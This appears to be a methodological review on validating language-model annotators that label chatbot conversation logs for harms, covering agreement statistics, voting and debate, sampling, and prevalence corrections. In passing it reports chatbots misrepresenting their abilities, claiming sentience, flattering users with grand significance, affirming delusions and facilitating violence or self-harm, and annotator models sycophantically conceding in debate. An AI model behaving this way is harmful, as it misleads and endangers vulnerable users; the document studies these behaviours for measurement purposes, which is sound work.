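A human majority can also be wrong, just as students can miss the evaluation in "really badly lost". Moore and colleagues found a few likely cases when they reviewed disagreements on the codes with the lowest agreement. In one message, the chatbot told a user, "I feel your feet on the Earth". Two of the three coders decided that this did not misrepresent the chatbot's abilities, but the model labelled it as a misrepresentation. The researchers concluded that the model's label was probably right, since a chatbot cannot feel a user's feet.

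In another message, the chatbot found infinite potential and "divine expression" in a user's painting of herself. The model and one coder thought this gave the user grand significance, but the other two coders did not. The researchers call one of these readings a mistake but don't make clear which. The model's answer looks correct under the written definition, which includes portraying the user as spiritually elevated.

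Some of the model's 30 extra flags in the random sample may therefore be right, and its precision may be somewhat higher than measured. But reviewing disagreements can only uncover human mistakes that the model did not share. If the coders and the model both overlooked something, the message counts as an agreement and nobody reads it again. A fair review would also include some messages on which the coders and the model all agreed.

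### Errors that fall unevenly

An annotator that makes more mistakes with one group of users than with another can create a false difference between the groups or hide a real one. For example, it might misread a dialect's slang as hostility, or miss distress in messages from someone still learning English.

Moore and colleagues could not have measured whether their annotator's accuracy varied with users' language, age or gender, because they had excluded eight logs in other languages and only four of the 19 participants gave their age and gender. Chu and colleagues knew their users' age and gender, but they report their annotator's accuracy only for all users together.

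One tentative finding was that when users expressed a belief, GPT-4.1 agreed with women more often than with men, by 19 percentage points. But Gemini, the annotator, had found only 31 to 46% of the replies in which a chatbot agreed with a belief. If it missed more of them in conversations with men, its errors would account for some of the gap.

Wang and Song come closest to measuring an uneven error. Luna was most likely to fill in an occupation for celebrities who had been in the public eye all year, doing so 30.7 percentage points more often than for invented names. The gap was 7.3 points for celebrities who had drawn attention for a single month, and zero for the few whom the model did not recognise. The three models also often guessed gender from a name alone, invented or not, although they were instructed to use only the text.

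Another of their tests suggests that graded answers need a separate check. The models rated job applicants' suitability for leadership from 1 to 10, based on notes that mentioned only hobbies. Gemini had never filled in a celebrity's occupation, age or country, but its average rating rose from 1.08 to 1.36 when the note had a famous name on it. A model's outside knowledge can evidently affect its scores even when it doesn't affect its factual labels. This is relevant to Moore and colleagues' annotator, which returns a score.

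To test whether a model makes more errors on some dialects than others, researchers could ask speakers of a dialect to rewrite a set of messages in it without changing the meaning, then check whether the model's labels change. To measure the error in real logs, they would need human labels for enough messages from each group.

### Models that label their own family's text

A model might also miss more problems in text from its own family, because a company may train its chatbot and its annotator on similar ideas of a good reply. If that training favours effusive praise, the annotator could fail to flag it. Sharma and colleagues' study is the most exposed to this risk, because Claude models rated conversations with Claude. Moore and colleagues largely avoided it by using a Google model to label logs that came mostly from OpenAI's models.

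Comparing two annotators would not be enough to detect whether a model is biased when it labels messages from its own developer's models. Gemini and Claude both come from outside OpenAI, yet one found two to three times as much pushback as the other in GPT-4.1's messages. If an OpenAI model had found even less than either, this bias would be only one possible explanation.

A proper test needs chatbots from two companies, an annotator from each, and human labels for all the messages. The bias would show up if each annotator missed more in its own company's messages than the other annotator did. Neither Moore and colleagues nor Chu and colleagues report such a test, so the bias is plausible for codes like theirs, but its size is unknown.

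### Whether several models help

Two models can agree because they make the same mistake. In Chu and colleagues' study, Claude and Gemini agreed on 86.5% of user states and 75.6% of chatbot responses. Both had received identical prompts, so any omission in the wording affected both. They may also have learned similar associations from similar training text.

How much a vote helps depends on whether the models make their mistakes on the same messages. Suppose three models each give the right yes/no label 80% of the time:

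| Overlap in the models' mistakes | Majority vote is right | All three agree | Share wrong when all three agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond chance | 90% | 52% | 1.5% |
| Half of each model's mistakes are on messages that mislead all three | 87% | 73% | 14% |
| All mistakes are on the same messages | 80% | 100% | 20% |

The models agree most often in the last row, where voting brings no improvement. High agreement can therefore reflect shared mistakes as well as accuracy, and human labels are needed to tell which.

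Chen and colleagues' results fall between these extremes. They compared a vote among all three models with two ways of settling disagreements between GLM-4.6 and GPT-OSS. In one, Qwen-3 acted as a judge and read both models' reasoning. In the other, the two models debated for up to two rounds before Qwen-3 decided. These are the F1 scores for the type of delusion:

| Method | All 122 transcripts | The 31 on which GLM and GPT-OSS disagreed |
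|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 alone | 0.777 | 0.615 |
| GPT-OSS alone | 0.762 | 0.603 |
| Vote of three models | 0.779 | not reported |
| Judge | 0.775 | 0.618 |
| Debate | 0.765 | 0.545 |

The vote barely beat the best single model here. It helped more with emotions, where it scored 0.839 with the simplest prompt and the best single model scored 0.813. On the disputed transcripts, debate did worse than either model alone.

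One debate, for example, was about a message in which the speaker said that people seemed to be researching them online for things to use against them, but added that such thoughts were irrational. The psychologists and GPT-OSS had both labelled it a persecutory delusion. GLM argued that a person who doubts a belief does not hold it with the conviction a delusion requires. GPT-OSS switched to GLM's answer in its first reply, and the judge confirmed that answer.

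Chen and colleagues attribute this to sycophancy, the tendency to go along with others. They cite earlier work by Wynn and colleagues that found the same in debates over questions with clear answers. Chen and colleagues may have contributed to the effect by telling each model to concede if the other's reasoning was more accurate. GLM's argument was also somewhat plausible, and the psychologists themselves had agreed on whether a transcript contained a delusion only 61.8% of the time before the third expert stepped in. The result is a good reason not to assume that debate helps, but it comes from just 31 disputed transcripts and doesn't prove that debate always hurts.

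Voting works best against a mistake that only one model makes. In Wang and Song's test, Gemini and Claude would have outvoted Luna every time it filled in a celebrity's occupation. Voting helps much less when a definition is vague or context is missing, because every model lacks the same information.

Disagreement between models also helps a team choose which messages people should read. When GLM and GPT-OSS agreed on the type of delusion, their shared labels had an F1 of 0.857, compared with about 0.61 for either model when they disagreed. A team with limited time can send the disputed messages to human coders first, as long as it also sends a random sample of the undisputed ones to catch mistakes that both models made.

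## Checking the labels against human coders

Researchers measure a model's labelling errors by having people label a sample of the messages, called the validation sample, and comparing their labels with the model's. The result depends on which messages are in the sample and how good the people's labels are.

### Why every code needs its own check

An annotator that does well on one code may do badly on another. Pangakis and colleagues argued this in 2023 from 27 labelling tasks. The median F1 was 0.71, but GPT-4 scored 0.81 on one task and 0.26 on another that used the same dataset. Precision and recall both exceeded 70% on eight tasks and both fell below 50% on three.

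GPT-4 is now an old model, but part of their argument still applies, because researchers can give ambiguous instructions to any model, however capable. *Keeping Humans in the Loop* (2024) repeats the advice to validate each new task, after finding that models did better on simple tasks than on those requiring cultural context. Most codes for harm in private conversations require that context.

Pangakis and colleagues recommend a two-stage procedure. At least two experts and the model label the same texts using the same codebook. The researchers first compare the labels on some of these texts and revise the codebook where the model goes wrong. They then measure the model's performance on the remaining texts, because its performance on the first set would partly reflect how closely they had fitted the codebook to those texts.

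In their own tests, one round of revision raised precision on most tasks but lowered recall more often than it raised it. A team that checks only overall agreement could miss this tradeoff.

### Calculating kappa

Kappa compares the agreement that researchers observe, p_o, with the agreement they would expect by chance, p_e:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

The random half of Moore and colleagues' validation sample, ten messages for each of the 28 codes, gives these counts:

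| | Human majority: yes | Human majority: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model: yes | 19 | 30 | 49 |
| Model: no | 6 | 225 | 231 |
| Total | 25 | 255 | 280 |

The model's label matched the majority label on 244 of 280 messages, so p_o is 0.871. The model labelled 17.5% of the messages yes, and the majority labelled 8.9% yes. If the two sets of labels were unrelated, both would be yes for 1.6% of messages (0.175 × 0.089) and both no for 75.1% (0.825 × 0.911). That makes p_e 0.767, and kappa is 0.104 / 0.233, or 0.448. With only 280 messages, the 95% interval for kappa is roughly 0.28 to 0.62.

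Kappa also depends on how common the behaviour is. The annotator in the first invented example catches 80% of real cases and wrongly flags about 4% of the other messages. Its kappa is 0.76 if half of all messages show the behaviour, 0.59 if 5% do, and 0.15 if 0.5% do. A low kappa for a rare code therefore doesn't mean that the model has higher error rates on that code. The usual verbal grades, such as "moderate" and "substantial", don't adjust for how common the behaviour is.

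Nor does kappa distinguish an annotator that misses cases from one that flags too many. Researchers should report precision and recall next to it.

### Mixing flagged and random messages

The headline kappa in Moore and colleagues' paper is 0.566, which is higher than the figure for either half of the sample:

| | Random half | Flagged half | Both halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human majority says yes | 9% | 59% | 34% |
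| Model says yes | 17.5% | 89% | 53% |
| Observed agreement | 87% | 69% | 78% |
| Chance agreement | 77% | 57% | 49% |
| Kappa, model with majority | 0.448 | 0.264 | 0.566 |
| Kappa among the people | 0.555 | 0.444 | 0.613 |
| Precision | 39% | 66% | 61% |
| Recall | 76% | 99% | 96% |

The people and the model both gave far more yes labels in the flagged half, and kappa counts that shared difference as agreement when the halves are combined. If the model's labels had been unrelated to the people's within each half, but both had given yes labels as often as they actually did, kappa would be zero in each half and 0.35 for the combined sample.

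That result is partly due to the model. The coders did not know which messages it had flagged, and they still found the behaviour much more often among those. But how much is due to the model depends on the half-and-half mix, which the researchers chose and which doesn't occur in the logs. Kappa among the human coders rises in the same way, from 0.555 and 0.444 to 0.613.

The random half is the better guide to how well the labels in the full logs match human judgement, though it gives every code equal weight. It is also the better guide to recall. The model had almost no opportunity to miss anything in the flagged half, so the combined recall of 96% is close to meaningless. In the random half, the model found 19 of 25 cases (76%, with a 95% interval of about 57 to 89%).

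Combining the halves also makes the model's score look closer to the human coders' score. Moore and colleagues describe the model's combined score of 0.566 as comparable to their own 0.613, but the gap is about twice as large in the random half and more than three times as large in the flagged half.

Even these gaps are probably too small, because the model's kappa measures agreement with a majority vote, while the human kappa measures agreement between individual coders. A majority vote is usually more accurate than the individual coders, so it is easier to agree with. Suppose three coders each give the right label 80% of the time, their mistakes are independent, and half of the messages show the behaviour. Kappa between any two of them is 0.36, but an equally accurate fourth coder would have a kappa of 0.48 with their majority vote. A model whose kappa with the majority only equals the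 kappa between coders is therefore somewhat worse than a human coder.

### Twenty messages per code

The combined figure also averages over codes that range from very reliable to nearly useless. Each code had 20 messages in the sample:

| Code | Messages the model flagged | Confirmed by the majority | Kappa, model with majority | Kappa among the people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User feels isolated | 10 | 9 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
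| Chatbot expresses romantic interest | 12 | 11 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Chatbot claims or implies sentience | 14 | 13 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| Chatbot facilitates violence | 10 | 3 | 0.30 | 0.88 |
| Chatbot misrepresents its abilities | 14 | 5 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| Chatbot ascribes grand significance | 13 | 4 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| Chatbot expresses platonic affinity | 6 | 1 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| Chatbot says others admire the user | 2 | 0 | 0.00 | −0.11 |
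| Chatbot dismisses counterevidence | 0 | 0 | undefined | −0.07 |

For admiration, kappa was zero even though the model's label matched the human coders' majority label on 18 of 20 messages (90%). The majority label was "no" for all 20, so a model that labelled any two messages "yes" would have matched it just as often.

The majority of human coders confirmed 4 of the 13 messages flagged for grand significance, a precision of 31% with a 95% interval of roughly 13 to 58%. For isolation, they confirmed 9 of 10, with an interval of about 60 to 98%. These samples are enough to show that the isolation code works better, but too small to tell whether most grand significance flags are wrong or slightly more than half are right. The model applied the grand significance code to 75,450 messages.

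The sample was supposed to include ten flagged messages for every code, but none of the 20 messages for dismissing counterevidence (the last row) counts as flagged. Across the whole sample, 30 messages drawn as flagged count as unflagged. The researchers may have drawn the messages at a cutoff of seven and then raised it to nine for four codes, which would explain these counts. The sample therefore contains no evidence about the model's precision on dismissing counterevidence, a code it applied to 6,145 messages. If the researchers chose the higher cutoffs after seeing these labels, the sample is also no longer an independent check on those four codes.

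The two codes for facilitating harm need close attention because they cover some of the most serious chatbot behavior the study reports. For each code, facilitating violence and facilitating self-harm, the majority confirmed only 3 of 10 flagged messages. The full logs contained just 179 messages flagged for violence and 106 for self-harm. Two of the researchers had already read all 214 messages flagged for users' violent or suicidal thoughts. If they had read these 285 as well, the study could have reported a count instead of a very uncertain estimate.

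Some figures in the preprint are inconsistent. For the code on misrepresented abilities, Moore and colleagues give kappas of 0.08 for the model and 0.45 for the people in the text, but 0.25 and 0.38 in the tables. The model's kappa works out to 0.25 from the counts in the table. They also write in one passage that the chatbot encouraged or facilitated violence after 17% of users' violent messages, but elsewhere give the figure as a third, as they do in the summary they posted with the published paper. Anyone quoting an agreement figure should check it against the version in the conference proceedings.

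### How many messages to check, and which

Researchers need about 100 flagged messages to estimate a precision near 50% to within 10 percentage points, and about 400 to estimate it to within 5. For 28 codes, the 10-point margin requires 2,800 messages, or 8,400 readings if three people read each message. Moore and colleagues did 1,680 readings. A team that can't do 8,400 could concentrate on the codes that its main claims depend on.

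Measuring recall requires many more messages. Pangakis and colleagues advise labelling 250 to 1,250 random texts per task, and significantly more when under 1% of texts show the behaviour. If 5% of messages show it, a random sample of 250 will contain about 12 cases, and a sample of 1,250 about 62. Messages expressing suicidal thoughts are far rarer: Moore and colleagues confirmed 69 in what must be nearly 200,000 user messages, so a random sample of 1,250 would probably contain none.

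When the annotator returns a score, the team can sample more efficiently by drawing separately from each score. Messages just below the cutoff are the most likely to be misses, so the team should read more of those and weight the results by how many messages received each score. If people read 100 of the 5,000 messages that scored just below the cutoff and find the behaviour in ten, that group contains about 500 missed cases. The team still needs to read some messages that scored zero, because a message containing a euphemism the model doesn't recognise could easily end up there.

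Pangakis and colleagues suggest another way to find doubtful labels. They had GPT-4 label each text at least seven times at a temperature of 0.6 and recorded how often it repeated its most common answer. It gave the same answer every time for 85% of the texts, and accuracy on these was 19 percentage points higher than on the rest. People can read the texts with inconsistent labels first. But a model can repeat the same mistake every time, so this method can't replace checking a random sample.

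The sample should also include messages from every participant. In the Moore study, a purely random draw would take nearly a third of its messages from one person's logs and almost none from the shortest logs. Several messages from one conversation provide less information than the same number from different people, since the model may repeat the same mistake throughout a conversation. The intervals above ignore this, so they are probably somewhat too narrow.

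### What the human labels are worth

Seven of the researchers in the Moore study served as coders, with three labelling each message. They did not see the model's labels, which is an important safeguard. But they had developed the codebook together over several rounds, so they may have remembered how the team settled hard cases even if nobody wrote the rule down. Their agreement with each other could therefore be higher than outsiders would reach. A team could test whether the written definitions are sufficient by giving them to trained coders who had no part in writing them.

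Less involved coders are not always a better reference. In the study of TED talks by Imamovic and colleagues, the models agreed more with an experienced linguist than with the students, who were not native English speakers and had not discussed their labels between rounds. If the researchers had used only the students' labels, they might have attributed the students' mistakes to the models.

A majority label also doesn't show how close the vote was. In the random half of Moore and colleagues' sample, 25 messages got a majority "yes", but only 13 of those were unanimous. In the flagged half, the coders were split on 113 of 280 messages. For the code on users who imply that the chatbot is sentient, six of the eight majority "yes" labels were two-to-one votes. With a different third coder, some of these labels would have been "no", and flags that were scored as correct would have been scored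 as errors.

A model can agree with the majority of human coders more than the coders agree with each other, so human agreement isn't strictly a ceiling on the model's score. For the chatbot's romantic interest, the model's kappa with the majority is 0.90, while the coders' kappa with each other is 0.60. But low human agreement limits what the comparison can show. The coders hardly agreed on platonic affinity, so the model's poor result there may be due to the definition. They agreed almost completely on facilitating violence, and all three had rejected at least six of the seven messages that the model wrongly flagged. A better definition of platonic affinity would probably help both the coders and the model, but for violence the researchers need to change the prompt, the cutoff or the model.

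### Messages with more than one defensible label

Coders sometimes disagree even when they all read carefully, as they might over whether "I'd be happy to help" implies sentience. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, study how such messages distort validation. They distinguish three sources of disagreement: real differences in interpretation, lapses of attention, and having to choose one answer when a coder thinks two are reasonable.

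People and models may make that choice differently. Suppose 30 of 100 messages are ambiguous and the coders, when forced to choose, always label them no. Annotator A labels the 70 clear messages correctly and labels the ambiguous ones yes. Annotator B labels the ambiguous ones no but gets ten of the clear ones wrong. Measured against the coders' labels, A is right 70% of the time and B 90%, so the researchers would choose B, even though all of A's labels are defensible and ten of B's are not.

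Guerdan and colleagues propose asking coders for a response set, meaning every answer they consider reasonable. For a yes/no code, that allows yes, no, or both. A "maybe" option works too if the instructions tell coders to use it whenever both answers are reasonable. The later version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, reports tests of nine commercial models on 11 rating tasks. Models chosen by the usual method, which forces coders to pick one answer, performed up to 31% worse than those chosen with response sets, though the usual loss may be much smaller.

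Researchers also have to decide how many coders must say yes before a label applies to a message, which Guerdan and colleagues treat as a policy decision. In Moore and colleagues' random half, 4.6% of the labels are yes if all three coders must agree, 8.9% if two must, and 16.8% if one is enough. The model labelled 17.5% yes, close to the last figure, although it flagged some messages that no coder had. Someone searching for people in danger might reasonably count a single yes, but a stricter rule would be better for supporting a claim that chatbots call themselves sentient.

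A score of 5 from Moore and colleagues' model could indicate doubt, but their coders could answer only yes or no. Letting the coders answer "both" would have added little work and shown which disagreements were real errors.

### Testing whether a model can replace a coder

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) describes a way to judge whether a model is good enough to replace a person, which no particular kappa or F1 proves. The test checks whether the model represents a group of coders about as well as one of the group's own members does. It needs at least three coders and, in most cases, 50 to 100 messages.

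The researchers leave out one coder at a time and compare both that coder and the model with the remaining coders. For example, Ana, Ben and the model might label a message yes while Carla labels it no. With Carla left out, the model wins because it matches both remaining coders and she matches neither. With Ana left out, she and the model tie because each matches Ben but not Carla.

Over all the messages, ρ_m is the share on which the model does at least as well as the excluded coder, and ρ_c is the share on which the coder does at least as well as the model. Ties count towards both. The model beats that coder if a statistical test supports

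ρ_m > ρ_c − ε

where ε is an allowance for the model being cheaper and faster. After a correction for running several tests, the model passes if it beats at least half of the coders.

Calderon and colleagues set ε at 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts, because experts' time costs more. The model can therefore be noticeably worse than an expert and still pass. That may be acceptable for rating summaries, but a team labelling messages about suicide might prefer a smaller ε and a larger sample. With ε at 0.1, the models that passed typically needed 100 to 150 items to pass.

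The researchers tried six models, all now outdated, on ten datasets. On nine of them, at least one model passed with some form of prompt. The dataset closest to this subject contains experts' ratings of the emotional support that language models offered to queer teenagers and young adults. Every model passed on one of its ten aspects, sensitivity. Only one or two passed on each of five others, and none passed on the remaining four. The models often failed on aspects that required emotional intelligence or an understanding of context. A single test for the whole dataset would have hidden these differences, just as a pooled kappa hides weak codes.

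The basic test has a serious weakness when behaviours are rare. An annotator that answered no to all 280 of Moore and colleagues' random messages would do worse than an excluded coder only on the 13 that all three coders labelled yes. It would match or beat the coder on the other 267, or 95%. If the votes had all come from the same three people, it would pass even with ε at 0.1, despite finding no cases. Calderon and colleagues offer a modified version for uneven labels, which is the better choice for checking codes for harm.

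In the Moore study, the set of three coders varied from message to message. *AltRA-Test* (2026) adapts the idea to panels like this. It tests whether a panel that includes the model agrees less than an all-human panel by more than a set margin. About 100 items are often enough for the test.

When human coders often disagree, the test by Calderon and colleagues is harder to pass, because nobody can consistently match coders who contradict each other. A model can still pass *AltRA-Test* in that situation, even though the labels contain almost no useful information, so researchers should always report the human agreement too. Neither test can detect a mistake that the model and the coders both make.

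### What two companion studies counted as good enough

Chu and colleagues compared Gemini's labels with those of individual people, which is fairer than comparing them with a majority. Two of the researchers labelled 300 exchanges, and their kappa with each other was 0.66. Gemini's kappa was slightly above that with one of them, at 0.70, and below it with the other, at 0.59.

All three kappas combine labels for users and chatbots. If the researchers calculated them over all 600 messages at once, combining the labels raised the figures, because a user category can never match a chatbot category, which lowers the agreement expected by chance. With 72% agreement and 30% chance agreement for both user and chatbot messages, kappa would be 0.60 for either group alone and 0.67 for both together. The comparison between the model and the people is still fair, since all three figures would rise.

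Gemini missed about two-thirds of the replies that pushed back or referred the user elsewhere, even though its overall kappa was good. It did much better on follow-up questions, with precision and recall both at 80%. The finding that GPT-4.1 asked distressed users fewer questions as the weeks went by is based on this category, so the 80% figures support it better than the overall kappa does.

Nguyen and colleagues report that open models could satisfactorily detect 12 of their 14 behaviours related to overreliance. They counted a result as satisfactory if F1 for the behaviour was at least 0.70 and macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "yes" and "no", was at least 0.80. They set these thresholds themselves because they found no established standard for the task.

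The human coders agreed with each other fairly well. Three to five people coded each transcript, and the researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does but allows the number of coders to vary. The median alpha for the reliance codes was 0.73. The lowest, 0.53, was for returning to the chatbot despite trying to stop, one of the two behaviours that no model detected.

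However, a behaviour passed if any one configuration reached the thresholds. Three models, three ways of choosing examples and two reasoning settings gave each behaviour 18 chances to pass, plus the majority votes. The researchers then reported the best configuration's score on the same labelled messages they had used to choose it. Some of the chosen configurations probably did well partly by luck and would score lower on new conversations. The researchers could have followed the two-stage procedure of Pangakis and colleagues, choosing the configuration on some users' messages and measuring its performance on other users' messages.

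Because positive cases were so common in the test sets, a label rated "satisfactory" there may be much less precise in the full conversations. Of the behaviours that passed, treating the chatbot as a genuine companion had the lowest F1, at 0.70. One message in five in the test sets showed this behaviour, but people found it in only about 3.6% of users' messages. If precision and recall were both 70% in the test sets, the same recall and rate of false flags would give a precision of about 26% in the full conversations. The true figure may be higher, because the researchers deliberately included difficult negative examples in the test sets.

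For the rarest behaviours, even a very high score is weak evidence. One configuration reached a perfect F1 of 1.0 on messages in which users say the chatbot makes them feel less alone, but the data contained only seven such messages, from four transcripts.

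## Estimating how common a behaviour is

A validation sample shows how often an annotator is wrong, and researchers can use those error rates to correct their estimate of how common a behaviour is. Many don't make this correction, including Moore and colleagues, who published the uncorrected share of flagged messages for 26 of their 28 codes.

### Why the flagged share is not the prevalence

The flagged messages include the real cases that the annotator caught and the other messages that it flagged by mistake:

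flagged share = recall × prevalence + false positive rate × (1 − prevalence)

The false positive rate is the share of messages without the behaviour that the annotator flags anyway. In the first invented example, 5% of the messages show the behaviour, recall is 80%, and the false positive rate is 4.2% (40 of 950). Correctly flagged messages and false positives each make up 4% of all messages, so the annotator flags 8% in total.

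The share of messages flagged equals the prevalence only if the annotator makes as many false flags as misses. For this annotator, that happens at a prevalence of about 17%. The flagged share is too high when the behaviour is rarer than that, and too low when it is more common. Even if the behaviour never occurred, the annotator would flag 4.2% of messages.

Most codes for harm apply to so few messages that false flags outnumber misses. The pushback code in Chu and colleagues' study is an exception, because their annotator missed most of the real cases.

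### Correcting with recall and specificity

Solving the equation for prevalence gives the first correction:

prevalence = (flagged share − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

Statisticians call this the Rogan-Gladen formula, after the two researchers who published it in 1978. They usually write it with specificity, the share of messages without the behaviour that the annotator correctly leaves unflagged, which is 1 minus the false positive rate:

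prevalence = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

In the example, this is (0.08 + 0.958 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.958 − 1), or 0.05. The numerator subtracts the rate of false flags that the annotator would produce if the behaviour never occurred, and the division corrects for missed cases.

The division can also magnify errors. If recall and specificity are both 60%, the denominator is 0.2, so an error of 1 percentage point in the flagged share becomes an error of 5 points in the prevalence. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, recommends reporting the denominator and distrusting corrected estimates when it is small. Earlier epidemiological work cited by Fiedler found that the corrected figure can be less accurate than the raw one. The corrected figure can also be negative if the flagged share in the logs is lower than the false positive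 rate in the validation sample.

An important advantage of the formula is that it still works when the behaviour is much more common in the validation sample than in the full data, provided that recall and specificity are the same in both. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this for models that grade other models' answers.

That condition can fail. In one of Fiedler's tests, a model graded two other models' answers to biology questions. The grader's recall plus specificity minus 1 was 0.53 on one model's answers and 0.18 on the other's. A team that uses error rates measured on a different chatbot's messages could therefore make its estimate worse.

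### Correcting with precision and misses

The second correction adds up the real cases among the flagged messages and those among the rest:

prevalence = flagged share × precision + unflagged share × miss rate

Here the miss rate is the share of unflagged messages that show the behaviour. In the example it is 10 of 920, or 1.1%. Flagged messages contribute 8% × 50% = 4 percentage points to the estimate, and unflagged messages contribute 92% × 1.1% ≈ 1 point, so the total is again 5%.

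This correction also removes the effect of the cutoff on the estimate. The three cutoffs flagged 14.6%, 8% and 2.8% of the same invented messages. Correcting each figure with that cutoff's precision and miss rate gives a prevalence of 5% in all three cases.

Which correction a team can use depends on how it chose the messages for people to label:

| How the team drew the sample | Recall and specificity | Precision and miss rate |
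|---|---|---|
| At random from all messages | Can use directly | Can use directly |
| Separately from flagged and unflagged messages | Must reweight first | Can use directly |
| Equal numbers with and without the behaviour, by human label | Can use directly | Must reweight first |

Fang and colleagues advise balancing the sample across labels, so that a few common categories don't dominate the evaluation. This is sensible for measuring recall, but in a half-and-half sample the invented annotator would have a precision of 95% and a miss rate of 17%. With those figures, the second formula would give a prevalence of 23.5%, nearly five times the true value.

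*Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) examines risk factors for psychological harm in chatbot responses. One person supplied 2,959 labels for 644 responses, which were selected partly to balance the classes because positive cases were rare. The model agreed with 92.4% of the labels, but the paper rightly warns that this figure describes agreement in the selected sample, not accuracy across all responses.

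### Corrected rates for the Moore study

Moore and colleagues' half-flagged, half-random sample suits the second correction, but they did not publish corrected rates. The last column below is calculated from their counts. It illustrates the method, but 20 labelled messages per code are too few to give reliable new estimates.

| Code | Flagged share | Flagged messages confirmed | Misses among unflagged | Corrected rate |
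|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot encourages or affirms | 65% | 15 of 18 | 0 of 2 | 54% |
| Chatbot ascribes grand significance | 37.5% | 4 of 13 | 0 of 7 | 11.5% |
| Chatbot misrepresents its abilities | 36.7% | 5 of 14 | 0 of 6 | 13.1% |
| Chatbot claims or implies sentience | 21.2% | 13 of 14 | 0 of 6 | 19.7% |
| User shows delusional thinking | 15.5% | 8 of 12 | 2 of 8 | 31.5% |

Correction lowers the rate for grand significance by more than two-thirds but barely changes the rate for claims of sentience. As a result, grand significance goes from looking much more common than claims of sentience to looking less common.

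The estimate for grand significance is very uncertain. Its precision could be from 13% to 58%, which puts correctly flagged messages at 5 to 22% of all chatbot messages. A check of seven unflagged messages found no misses, but that result is compatible with a miss rate as high as 35%, which would add another 22 points. Both extremes are unlikely to occur together, but the true rate could plausibly be 6% or 25%.

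The human coders confirmed almost every sentience flag, so false flags are a small problem. But only six messages represent the 79% of chatbot messages that the model did not flag.

Correcting for missed messages doubles the rate of delusional thinking from the published 15.5% to 31.5%, but two-thirds of the corrected rate comes from two unflagged messages that the coders judged to be misses. If they had happened to find no misses, the corrected rate would have been 10%. The 31.5% is too uncertain to quote as a finding, but the 15.5% is no more reliable.

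The correction also assumes that precision was the same for every participant, because the published shares are averages of participants' individual rates, while the confirmed flags come from a sample of everyone's messages. Using the share of all chatbot messages that were flagged instead, about 38.5% for grand significance, gives a corrected rate of 11.9%.

The error bars in the study's main chart show only how much the rates vary between participants, and are calculated as if every label were correct. Moore and colleagues do recommend "a healthy uncertainty" about proportions that come from LLM annotators. They advise using their tool only for broad statistics or to select messages for people to read.

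### How much the model's labels add

A team that labels a random sample by hand could use that sample alone to estimate how common a behaviour is. The model's labels for the rest of the corpus are useful only if they make the estimate more precise.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a general way to combine the two sets of labels. For a simple average such as a prevalence, the calculation is short:

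prevalence = flagged share in the corpus − (false positives − misses) / messages in the labelled sample

Suppose a model flags 30% of a large corpus. People label 500 random messages from it and find that the model made 60 false positives and missed 20 cases. The model therefore overcounted by 40 messages, or 8% of the sample, so the corrected estimate of prevalence is 30% − 8% = 22%.

The standard error measures how far an estimate typically falls from the true value because of chance in the sampling. If the corpus is so large that its own sampling error is negligible, the standard error depends on how much the model's mistakes vary from message to message:

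standard error = √[(share of messages with an error − net error²) / n] = √[(0.16 − 0.08²) / 500] = 0.0175

With the human labels alone, the standard error would be √(0.22 × 0.78 / 500), or 0.0185. The 95% interval runs from 18.6% to 25.4% with the model's labels and from 18.4% to 25.6% without them. Labelling the entire corpus with the model improved the estimate about as much as 60 more human labels would have.

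The gain is small because the model mislabels 16% of messages, nearly as many as show the behaviour. A better annotator would help far more. One that made 10 false positives and 5 misses in the sample would reduce the standard error to 0.0077, assuming the same prevalence. Matching that without a model would take nearly 2,900 human labels.

The basic method also uses the model's labels inefficiently, because it counts every flag as a full case. Suppose the model flagged 150 of the 500 messages, 60% of its flags were correct, and about 6% of the unflagged messages were cases it missed. A flag then raises the chance that a message is a real case by about 54 percentage points, not 100. *PPI++* (2023) presents a version that multiplies the model's labels by a weight, which would be about 0.54 here.

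Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that, for yes/no labels in large samples, the best-weighted version is equivalent to an efficient estimate built from precision and the miss rate. The second correction above therefore makes better use of the labels than either the basic method or the Rogan-Gladen formula. For the same 500 messages, all the corrections give 22%, but with different standard errors:

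| Method | Standard error | Human labels that would do as well alone |
|---|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen | 0.0247 | about 280 |
| Human labels alone | 0.0185 | 500 |
| Basic prediction-powered inference | 0.0175 | about 560 |
| Precision and misses | 0.0148 | about 780 |

A mediocre annotator improves the estimate a little with the basic method and moderately with the best one. With the Rogan-Gladen formula, the team would have got a better estimate by ignoring the model's labels.

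Chen, Lu and colleagues found the same ranking of methods in real data, where people had voted on which of two chatbots gave the better answer. They used two OpenAI models as judges and a random 10% of the human votes for the correction, and repeated this for 1,000 random splits. In some cases, none of the uncorrected intervals contained the true result. Intervals from the efficient methods contained it about as often as intended and were 27 to 30 percentage points wide. The Rogan-Gladen intervals were 76 to 96 points wide, which made them almost uninformative. Even the efficient methods gave wide intervals because each sample had fewer than 50 human votes.

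Lee and colleagues worked out when the Rogan-Gladen estimate beats human labels alone. If the model's recall and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85% even when half of the messages show the behaviour. By the same formula, both must exceed about 96% when 5% of messages show it. None of the seven models that Lee and colleagues tested on a similar set of human votes was accurate enough, although one was on an easier task.

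The basic version of prediction-powered inference also works poorly for uncommon behaviours. It helps only if the annotator makes fewer mistakes than there are real cases, roughly. In the first example, the annotator makes 50 mistakes per 1,000 messages, and 50 of those messages are real cases, so the basic method would give a slightly worse estimate than the human labels alone.

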